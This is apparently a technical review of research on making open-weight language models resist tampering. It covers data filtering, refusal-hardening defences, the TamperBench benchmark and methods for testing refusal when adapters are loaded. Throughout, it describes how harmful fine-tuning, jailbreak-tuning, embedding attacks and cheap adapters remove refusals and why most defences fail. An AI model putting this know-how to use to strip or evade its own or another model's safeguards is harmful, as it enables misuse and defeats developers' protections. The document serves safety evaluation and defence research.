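A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The models whose training data had individual medical words and phrases removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. Removing whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the successful models learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar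 text, which is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for fine distinctions within it.

### What a module must contain to undo each safeguard

A module can make a refusing model comply by changing only how the model responds, because the answers are already in the base model's weights. This is why so little training can be enough, as with the 100 harmful examples that Lee and colleagues used. AntiDote is designed to make the model's responses harder to change, but if a module changes them anyway, all of the model's knowledge is available again.

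To make a filtered model useful for harm, a module has to supply the missing facts. Its maker must have those facts in a form suitable for training, and the module must be large enough to hold them. Size does not seem to be a serious obstacle, since two of the four fine-tuning runs against each Deep Ignorance model trained only an adapter. A module could also be a collection of documents or a search tool that puts the facts into the prompt without changing the weights. If the filtered model also has refusal training, the module has to overcome both safeguards.

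Either kind of hardening is less valuable than it looks from the cost figures, because a module only has to be made once. The first person to make it pays the $100, or even $200,000 for collecting the text, but anyone else who gets the file can load it for almost nothing. Hardening can therefore reduce the number of people able to make a harmful module, but it does little to reduce the number who use one. Removing the file from a public site would help limit use, though existing copies would remain.

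### Making missing knowledge harder to restore

Work from 2026 has made filtering more effective, at least in small experiments. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents, which cuts far less of the useful text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

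Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression to filtering. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In its simplest form, the step is

θ ← θ + cη∇L_removed(θ)

where L_removed is the loss on those documents, η is the normal step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient, so adding it raises the loss. Filtering alone leaves the model to pick up whatever medicine it can from the remaining text, and suppression pushes against that.

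They then measured how much medical text each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. For models with about a billion parameters, filtering alone required 0.10 million tokens and suppression required 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The model got very slightly worse on general text and somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

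The ratio is impressive, but even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. On medical questions, the suppressed model's advantage over a model trained on data with individual words and phrases removed had also disappeared by the end of a longer fine-tuning run. Filtering alone withstood fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens in Deep Ignorance but only 0.10 million here, so these figures depend heavily on the model and the measure. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers well before it can answer questions about them.

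Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, which they trained without viral proteins. The larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins and took more computing to restore, while their ability on other proteins hardly changed. But training on the removed data restored the largest model's lost performance for about $80. A growing cost is useful only if it becomes large compared with what an attacker can spend, and $80 is far too little.

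### Limits in theory

It may seem that a model which contains no trace of a dangerous subject must be slow to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that this does not follow. Their simplest counterexample is a model with one weight a, which receives an input x of either −1 or 1 and outputs ax. The correct output is x itself. With a = 0 the model always outputs 0, so its output reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is

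L = ½(a − 1)²

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore changes a from 0 to 1, and the model is perfect. How fast a model learns depends on how its outputs respond to changes in the weights, which can be the same whether or not the model knows anything yet.

They also tested the Deep Ignorance models. After the same short fine-tuning run, the strong-filter model got 58.5% of its training questions right and the unfiltered model got 68.9%. When they rewrote the strong-filter model's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that left its behaviour unchanged, it reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to fine-tuning once such rewriting is taken into account.

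The results don't fully support that conclusion. On questions outside the training set, the unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the filtered model 45.3% and the rewritten filtered model 54.0%. Rewriting closed more than half of the gap, and the remaining difference is uncertain because there were only three runs of each model. The experiment is good evidence that the speed of recovery is a poor measure of how much knowledge a filter has removed. It doesn't show that filtering is pointless, and according to the same paper, removing information can still be useful.

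*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing down training, including the one the paper proposes, with a linear increase in model size. The proof does not cover every kind of hardening, but Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that, in practice, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome.

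A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still prevent accidental loss of safeguards, for example when someone fine-tunes a model on customer-service records. The evidence for filtering is strongest in this case, since harmless training did not restore the missing knowledge. The corresponding test for refusal is to fine-tune a hardened model on purely harmless data. The AntiDote paper is unclear about whether it includes this test, because it describes the data in its benchmark tests both as benign and as 20% harmful.

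## Testing 21 open-weight models with one benchmark

Developers of a hardening method usually choose the attack, test prompts and scorer used to evaluate it. AntiDote's narrow lead over Booster, for example, comes from a test that AntiDote's developers designed. *TamperBench* puts hardened and ordinary models through the same attacks and scores them all the same way.

### Why earlier results could not be compared

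Repeating a developer's own test can change the result. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. One version is meant to keep biosecurity knowledge inaccessible. After real attacks, the model trained with it averaged 35.2% on the biosecurity part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds. The most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the model without TAR.

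Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. The original test always presented the training data in the same order. When they shuffled it, the worst of five runs at some settings left the hardened model almost as harmful as the original model. Results also depended on the prompt format. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but over 45% when the same questions were in the model's usual chat format.

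An attacker can try again and keep the best result, so a single run or an average over several attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Most developers of leading open-weight models publish no tests against such attacks. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### How the benchmark works

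TamperBench covers nine kinds of tampering, a term that here includes accidental changes as well as deliberate ones:

- fine-tuning on openly harmful data, either with every weight trainable or with an adapter (two kinds)
- harmful fine-tuning in a second language
- jailbreak-tuning, which is fine-tuning that makes a model easier to jailbreak (three kinds)
- fine-tuning on harmless text, either with every weight trainable or with an adapter (two kinds)
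- an embedding attack, which interferes with the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone

The outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on the training settings, so TamperBench searches for the settings that do the most damage:

1. Choose settings, fine-tune the model, and measure its harmfulness and general ability.
2. Repeat this for 40 trials, using earlier results to guide later choices.
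3. Discard every trial in which general ability fell by more than 10% of its starting value.
4. Report the most harmful model that remains.

TamperBench runs the embedding attack with one fixed configuration because it takes much more computing than the other eight kinds of tampering. Each of those eight gets 40 trials on each of the 21 models, which produces 6,720 altered models.

Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, developed because many tests counted any answer without a refusal as a successful attack. A language model reads each prompt and answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With the two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

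score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A compliant answer rated 5 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant but nonsensical answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An average of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were harmful, as an attack success rate of 85% would.

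Souly and colleagues compared the score with human ratings of 1,361 answers and found an average error of 0.077. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.484 on average. The researchers chose prompts that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has stopped refusing, but weak evidence that it could help with tasks that require expert knowledge.

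### Why the attacker has to keep the model useful

General ability here means accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. A model that starts at 45% must still score at least 40.5% for a trial to count.

Qwen3-8B shows why the limit is necessary. Without it, the search for the most harmful version under full fine-tuning picked one whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. That version scored as harmful on StrongREJECT but would give little real help with a harmful project. StrongREJECT can miss such failures because a wrong answer can still be specific and convincing.

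The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary, and loosening it to 20% raised harmfulness further, most clearly in two of the smaller Qwen3 models. MMLU-Pro seems a reasonable stand-in for general ability. In 28 cases where tampering lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, maths and coding also fell in at least 79% of cases.

### Every model became harmful

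Worst-case harmfulness, a model's highest score under any of the nine kinds of tampering, exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. For the unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually strong attack.

The table separates harmfulness from refusal for some of the models. "Base" in a Qwen3 model's name means that it is the pretrained version.

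| Model | Average harmfulness after harmful tampering | Harmful prompts still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.76 | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 10% |

The pretrained Llama-3-8B also refused 10% of requests after tampering, the same as its instruction-tuned version, so refusal training had left almost no measurable protection. In the Qwen3 family, models with post-training ended up slightly less harmful than their pretrained versions, but in the Llama family they ended up more harmful. The instruction-tuned Llama models gave better answers in general, and this carried over to their harmful answers.

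The smallest Qwen3 model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version but gave vaguer and less convincing answers, so its lower score is not a sign of stronger safeguards. The models' scores also differed before any tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64, so its worst case of 0.90 reflects both weak initial refusal and the effect of the attack.

Harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful, with little loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 across the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 under harmful tampering. Each result comes from the most harmful of up to 40 trials, so harmless fine-tuning may usually do much less damage than this.

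### Hardened models did little better

The 21 models include five published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. TAR was the most resistant of these. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the unhardened model's 0.88, and after harmful tampering it still refused 38% of harmful prompts, compared with 10% for the unhardened model.

However, the hardening also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the unhardened model scored about 0.45. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model failed to give an answer letter in 22% of its responses, but when a language model graded the content of the answers instead, the score rose only to 0.24. Qi and colleagues had seen similar damage in the biosecurity version of TAR. That version scored 4.8% on GSM8K maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the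 original model, and often gave nonsensical answers to basic biology questions.

The extra refusals suggest that TAR made refusal somewhat more durable. But the 10% limit is relative to the hardened model's own starting score, and hardening had already removed around half of the model's ability, so an attacker who stays within the limit still ends up with a weak model. Few developers would want to release a model with that much less ability for a modest gain in protection.

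The other notable result was for CRL, short for contrastive representation learning. As *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) explains, this kind of training compares an example a with a similar example p and a dissimilar one n:

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two internal representations and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the dissimilar example is farther away than the similar one by at least m. CRL uses this loss to group harmful prompts together inside the model, which should make detailed harmful answers harder to produce. It reduced harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after harmful tampering was 0.85 with or without it. CRL was designed to resist hostile prompts and embedding attacks, so its failure against fine-tuning is not very surprising.

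An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* described this defence, which it called Triplet, as a leading one. The later version emphasises that current defences largely fail. Both can be true, since the best of several weak defences may still offer little protection.

TamperBench also built seven defences into its software and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This produced 21 hardened models in addition to the original 21.

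| Defence | What it does before release | Result after harmful tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Weakens the effect of a simulated harmful training step | Within 0.04 of the unhardened score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CRL | Groups harmful prompts together inside the model | Same as Booster |
| RSN-Tune | Trains refusal into neurons that ordinary tasks don't need | Same as Booster |
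| SDD | Teaches irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, so that harmful training also damages ability | Same as Booster |
| TAR | Trains against a simulated fine-tuning attack | 0.85 → 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
| T-Vaccine | Trains refusal while disturbing selected layers | At least 0.70, with ability nearly destroyed on the Llama models |
| CTRL | Rewrites training answers into more predictable text | Same as T-Vaccine |

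Differences of up to 0.04 are too small to mean much, because Souly and colleagues estimate that their 313 prompts can measure an average score to within about 0.05.

The results in the table are not a fair test of every method. CTRL cut MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from about 0.4 to about 0.08, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so the data or the training settings probably caused the drop. For RSN-Tune, TamperBench's developers found no evidence that their implementation worked as intended, and they got no benefit from the original code either. The result for Booster is more informative because the developers' implementation had worked in a separate check on Llama-2-7B, where it lowered post-attack harmfulness from 0.18 to 0.03.

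### Why Booster's protection runs out

The design of Booster helps to explain why it can pass one test and fail another. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, train the model to minimise

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w′)]

- w is the model's weights, and f(w) is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts.
- h(w) is the loss on harmful answers, which is lower when the model is more likely to give them.
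- w′ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful training.
- λ sets the strength of the defence.

The bracket measures how much the model learns from that one step. Suppose a harmful step would lower h from 3.0 to 2.4 in an ordinary model. With Booster, the same step might lower it only to 2.9. But the formula covers only the first step from the released weights, so it doesn't limit how much the model learns from later steps, after the weights have moved.

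*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when harmful training continues. The study applied six defences, including Booster and SDD, to four chat models and measured the models repeatedly during training. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the strongest setting, the models with a defence finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the model without one reached 0.528. These scores are not directly comparable with TamperBench's because the prompts and the scorer version differed.

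A defence called VAA was a partial exception. It kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout, but that model also started with much lower general ability, at 0.425 instead of 0.664. Each combination of model, defence and setting had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results went in the same direction in all 72 runs, which is strong evidence that these defences mostly delay the damage. Neither this study nor TamperBench tested AntiDote.

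### Tuned defences against a weaker attack

Some of these methods were never meant to withstand a full-strength attack, so TamperBench used a weaker one, with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. It tuned each defence against the most damaging version of this attack that it found on the unhardened model. It then searched again for attacks on the hardened model, in case the defence worked only against the attack it was tuned on.

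| Model | Tuned defence | Harmfulness after the weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | Booster | 0.56 → 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | A simplified version of TAR | 0.39 → 0.22 |

The Qwen3-8B result is very good and shows that Booster's default settings can understate what the method can do. But the benefit varied a lot between models, and none of it remained under the full-strength adapter attack, after which every hardened model scored at least 0.82. Tuning also reduced Booster's MMLU-Pro loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.14 to 0.08, but the smaller loss is still about 18% of the model's original score, more than an attacker is allowed to lose under the benchmark.

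### Whether the weaker attack represents an accident

The weaker attack fairly closely resembles accidental contamination of a dataset. Huang and colleagues designed Booster for a similar case, in which customers upload partly harmful data to a fine-tuning service. Qi and colleagues compare a defence with such a narrow aim to a safe rated to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, because the protection is limited but clearly defined.

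The test is also harsher than an accident would be, because its search keeps the settings that make the model most harmful, while an honest user keeps those that make it best at the task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose settings by task accuracy when they fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four harmless tasks. In seven of the eight cases, the share of harmful answers stayed within 3 percentage points of its starting value. In the eighth, it rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but that model was trained on multiple-choice questions, where the scorer often mistook one-character answers for unsafe ones.

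Accidental damage was still common in the copies that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data, and not every user chooses settings carefully. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues found that poorly chosen settings worsened the loss of safety. The most harmful of 40 trials is a reasonable estimate of how badly a careless user could do, but not of what will happen to a typical user.

The weaker attack may also use too little harmful data. The number of steps implies roughly 1,000 training examples, about 20 of them harmful. As with layer freezing, protection against so few harmful examples is weak evidence of protection against a larger dataset with the same harmful share.

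The weaker attack also leaves out accidents in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakens refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the harmless examples responsible can get past filters designed to catch harmful ones, so filtering the data first may not prevent these accidents. Booster's formula simulates only harmful training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to help here.

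The weaker attack is therefore a fair test of light contamination in a small dataset, but not of accidental damage in general. It would be better to choose the training settings by task performance, use datasets of realistic size, and test harmless data separately from lightly contaminated data.

### What the benchmark does not cover

Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Preliminary tests on two larger ones suggest that size alone offers no protection. After harmful adapter training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model in its family, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. These tests used 30 trials and at most two kinds of attack per model.

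TamperBench covers only defences that try to preserve refusal, so its results don't apply to data filtering. It also reports the model's results at the end of each trial, which can hide how quickly refusal disappeared. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one number.

TamperBench trains each adapter for the model it is testing and never combines adapters, which is its main gap for people who use modules made by others. Its results are good evidence that one harmful adapter can remove refusal, even from a hardened model, but they don't show what happens when someone loads several separately made modules together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists model merging, fine-tuning and pruning among the changes that a worst-case test should cover.

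The benchmark also doesn't test modules that restore refusal to a model whose refusals have been removed. It searches for the largest rise in harmfulness from a model's starting score, but testing a restoring module would need to start with a model that complies with harmful requests and measure how far harmfulness falls.

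## How to test refusal with modules loaded

A test of a restoring module, or of several modules at once, has to vary the base model as well as the modules. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security similarly treats a model's safety training as a separate test variable, because the same attack or defence can give very different results on pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

### A grid of eight models

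The simplest complete design tests two base models, the original and a stripped copy, each with no module, a task module, a safety module, and both modules. The table shows how much published evidence on refusal exists for each of the eight combinations.

| Base model | No module | Task module | Safety module | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In almost every study | Plenty, including 120 adapters from Cao and colleagues | Several studies | Some, mostly with both parts made by one team |
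| Stripped copy | In most studies of harmful fine-tuning | Apparently none | Little, mainly six public copies | Apparently none |

The two empty cells matter to a business that unknowingly builds on a stripped copy, adds a medical adapter and then wants refusals back. The evidence in the top right cell is also weaker than it looks, because Aharon and colleagues merged adapters from unrelated publishers, as real operators do, but measured only maths, programming and similar skills. Tests like those by Arazzi and colleagues need a third row, because the public adapters they repaired were built on pretrained models that had never learned to refuse.

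Each comparison between two cells answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference in refusal measures |
|---|---|
| Original with task module, against original alone | Refusal that the task module removes |
| Original with safety module, against original alone | What the safety module adds to a model that already refuses |
| Stripped copy alone, against original alone | Refusal lost in the stripping |
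| Stripped copy with safety module, against stripped copy alone | Refusal that the safety module restores |
| Both modules, against the safety module alone on the same base | Whether the task module undermines the safety module |

Four cells from one row also show whether the modules interact. If R is the refusal rate, then

interaction = R(both) − R(task) − R(safety) + R(none)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts alone, 80% with the task module and 96% with the safety module. If the modules' effects added, it would refuse 86% with both. A measured rate of 70% would give an interaction of −16 points, which is the loss beyond the sum of their separate effects. The formula works badly when the rates are close to 100%, because a module can bring the model much closer to complying without changing the rate. The prompts should therefore include some that the original model refuses only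 part of the time.

The base models need checking first. Lee and colleagues left a Mistral model out of their experiments because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful prompts to begin with, so there was little refusal to lose. They also excluded most runs in which harmful training had left refusal above 20%. Otherwise, refusals that survived the training would be attributed to the module meant to restore them. The modules need checking too, since many public adapters don't match the base model or have almost no effect.

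An operator who only wants to know whether the set of modules they will deploy is safe can test just that set. The rest of the grid is for finding which part caused a failure, and for researchers who want to make a general claim about a module.

### Refusing and being harmless are different results

Many studies measure only how often a model gives harmful answers and count everything else as a refusal. Lee and colleagues measured refusal and harm separately, by searching the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and by using Llama Guard to classify the answer as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, or about 11%. Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these answers safe even though they contained no standard refusal phrase, and rated the other 736 unsafe even though they contained one.

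Counting every safe answer as a refusal would therefore have overstated the refusal rate by about 9 percentage points on average. When Lee and colleagues trained six models without restrictions, 7% of the answers were safe but contained no refusal phrase. The share rose to 30% when they froze layers during training, and two thirds of those answers contained a legal or ethical warning. One model, asked to teach people cyberbullying, replied, "No, it's best to be respectful and kind when interacting with others online."

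That reply gives no harmful help, so a business might be satisfied with it, but a researcher studying whether the trained refusal survived would count it differently. Both counts belong in the results, and more detailed labels make them easier to interpret. Cao and colleagues had two language models sort every answer into refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. For the models trained with adapters, the two judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied.

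Judges do not always agree on whether a model has complied with a harmful request. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three judges each agreed with the main judge on 85% to 91% of 467 answers to such requests. They agreed with it more often, 94% to 95% of the time, on whether a model had refused a harmless request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise reports that measurements of over-refusal were stable but judges of harmful compliance differed widely. This makes sense because a refusal is usually easy to recognise, while judging harm means deciding how much help is too much.

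Disagreement between judges about individual answers doesn't always change the conclusion, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *Safeguarding LLMs*, the defended model's compliance rate was between 1.96% and 2.82% with all four judges. But a tester can't know in advance whether errors will cancel, so it is worth using two judges from different families and reading a sample of the answers they disagree on.

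### Broken answers and refused harmless requests

A module can damage a model so badly that it stops giving harmful answers because it no longer writes sensible ones. One common check is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | earlier text))

A perplexity of 3 means that, on average, the model was about as uncertain as if choosing between three equally likely tokens. Lee and colleagues counted a refusal only if its perplexity under the original model was below 50. This rejects most gibberish but misses answers that keep repeating one phrase, because repetition is easy to predict. Of 28,417 answers that passed as coherent refusals, 1,273 were broken in this or a similar way. About 90% of those came from a single control experiment, so the main results were hardly affected, but a second check for repeated phrases takes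 little effort.

Incoherent answers can also make a safety method look better than it is. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, the share of its answers that Llama Guard labeled harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. With Safe LoRA, the projection method, the share was 4.5%. Llama Guard wrongly labels many one-letter answers unsafe, so some of the apparent safety gain may come from more coherent answers.

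Over-refusal needs its own test, with both ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The right comparison is the original model, because a stripped copy may refuse no harmless requests at all, and a restoring module that works will often raise over-refusal a little. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the original models refused 3.5% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the stripped ones refused none, and the repaired ones refused 0.8%. The repaired models still refused fewer of these requests than the originals did, so the rise from 0% to 0.8% is no reason to reject the repair.

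Testers have to measure task performance for each module alone as well as for the full set. Aharon and colleagues found that an adapter trained on maths problems, loaded by itself, lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a different set of maths problems, from 70.7% to 66.0%. Without that result, someone testing the full set might blame the other modules for the loss.

A safeguard can also weaken refusal outside the subject it targets. In a 2024 study, Qi and colleagues tested a version of TAR designed to suppress biosecurity knowledge. It gave harmful answers to 32.2% of requests in one general set of harmful requests and 18.8% in another, compared with 22.2% and 4.3% for the original model. Tests of a safety module for one danger should therefore include requests about others.

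### How retesting has changed conclusions

The same 2024 study is the main reason to distrust a single successful test of a defence. Qi and colleagues found that the fine-tuning software could change the result, as could random seeds and prompt formats. They replaced the original training program with a widely used one, keeping the model, data and main settings the same. The model hardened with RepNoise then became as harmful as the unhardened model. They recommend that developers state exactly which changes a defence should withstand and search thoroughly for failures within those limits.

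In a June 2026 study, Vishnubhotla and colleagues re-examined methods meant to preserve safety during ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that earlier work often chose training settings without tying them to any goal, and neglected how well the fine-tuned model performed its task. A method can look safe in such a test because the model has barely learned the task.

One study fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. For each model and dataset, it tried two adapter ranks and two choices of which matrices to adapt, and tested the model after each of five passes through the data. Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check, so the study could choose settings by accuracy, as a practitioner would. It measured safety with 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks.

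The choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly harmful questions from BeaverTails. The choice of judge mattered too. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, the rate of harmful answers measured by Llama Guard fell between the first and last training passes, while the rate of compliance measured by another judge rose. Results also depended on when the model was tested, because safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered.

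They then compared an ordinary adapter with the most accurate and the safest versions of Safe LoRA. For four of the sixteen combinations of model and task, the table shows accuracy and then the rate of harmful answers, both in percent.

| Model and task | Original | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
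| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

Someone who tested only Llama on maths and chose the most accurate version would recommend Safe LoRA, because it halved the rate of harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy. The safest version for Llama on maths, however, lost nearly all of what the model had learned. On Qwen3-8B and science questions, the same method made the model less accurate and more harmful. A result for one model and task is therefore a poor guide to others, though these results don't show that Safe LoRA is a bad method.

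The figures in the last column are also slightly too favourable, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same questions to choose the safest version and to report its safety. Aharon and colleagues avoided this problem in their merging experiments by choosing settings on a separate set of maths problems. A test of safety modules could likewise set aside some harmful prompts for choosing between versions.

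### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues propose five checks, based on failures in their own experiments. They designed the checks for defences that protect a particular part of a model, but all five apply to modules too.

Refusal tests should include an attacker who knows the defence. In one study, refusal fell to 0.00 under both main defences, freezing layers and removing the largest parts of an update, once the attacker could adapt. This attacker could be a publisher who knows how a module host tests uploads, or a customer of a hosted service who knows its safety module and writes prompts to get around it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, so a test limited to fine-tuning is incomplete. Li and colleagues also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another stage.

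A refusal test should cover a range of attack strengths. Layer freezing preserved refusal in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on five harmful examples but not after one hundred, so either result alone would be misleading. Testers can also vary the strength at which each module is loaded and report where refusal starts to fail.

Refusal tests should include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. In tests by Lee and colleagues, adding the refusal direction back to Qwen2.5-14B looked like a near-perfect repair on harmful prompts, but the model also refused 66% of harmless ones.

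**Compare the defence with a matched control.** Projecting an adapter onto a safety subspace, as Safe LoRA does, also makes its update smaller. Refusal might come back simply because the adapter has become weaker. Lee and colleagues tested this by shrinking the original update to the same size without changing its direction:

ΔW_control = (‖ΔW_projected‖ / ‖ΔW‖) ΔW

After two kinds of ordinary harmful training, one version of the projection restored refusal to 0.88–0.96 and 0.80–0.94. Shrinking alone restored it to 0.48–0.78 and 0.28–0.70, so the choice of directions clearly helped. There was no measurable difference between projection and shrinking against two attacks designed to evade a different repair. For a safety module, a suitable control would be an adapter with an equally large update, trained on unrelated harmless text. If that adapter restores as much refusal, the safety training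 can't explain the restoration.

A defence that sometimes fails is more useful if the operator can tell when it has failed. Lee and colleagues' detector caught three of 14 failed repairs, all from one informed attack that left an unusual pattern in the weights. Testing against that attack alone would have made the detector look excellent.

### What the model could do without its refusals

A refusal rate doesn't show how much harm a model could do if the refusals disappeared. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, present software for estimating this. It compares a released model with a stripped copy and gives each of them a score:

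effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a knowledge test × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The safety gap is the stripped copy's score minus the original's. The toolkit measures accuracy with WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. It takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse can't hide the model's knowledge. It measures compliance on a separate set of open-ended dangerous requests.

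Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while copies with refusals removed complied with up to 95%. The gap therefore grew with model size, even though most of the original models scored below 0.05. Testing only the released models would not have revealed this growth.

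The score is a rough estimate because it uses a model's accuracy on the harmless questions in the knowledge test in place of its accuracy on dangerous requests, which may be lower. Guessing also raises the score. A model that knows nothing but always complies would score 0.25, because each question has four options. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero turns 55% into 40% and 85% into 80%, which makes the difference between small and large models look bigger.

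Some stripped copies also scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on written answers to harmless trivia questions, although their multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, so the toolkit measures answer quality separately.

The toolkit compares only the two cells without modules, but the same score would work for a restoring module:

share of the gap closed = (stripped − stripped with module) / (stripped − original)

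If the original scores 0.03, the stripped copy 0.60, and the stripped copy with the module 0.15, the module has closed 79% of the gap. The toolkit's other measurements would show whether it did this by restoring refusal or by damaging the model's knowledge.

### How many prompts and how many runs

Small tests can't support strong claims about safety. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 50 harmful prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers on such prompts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

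(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

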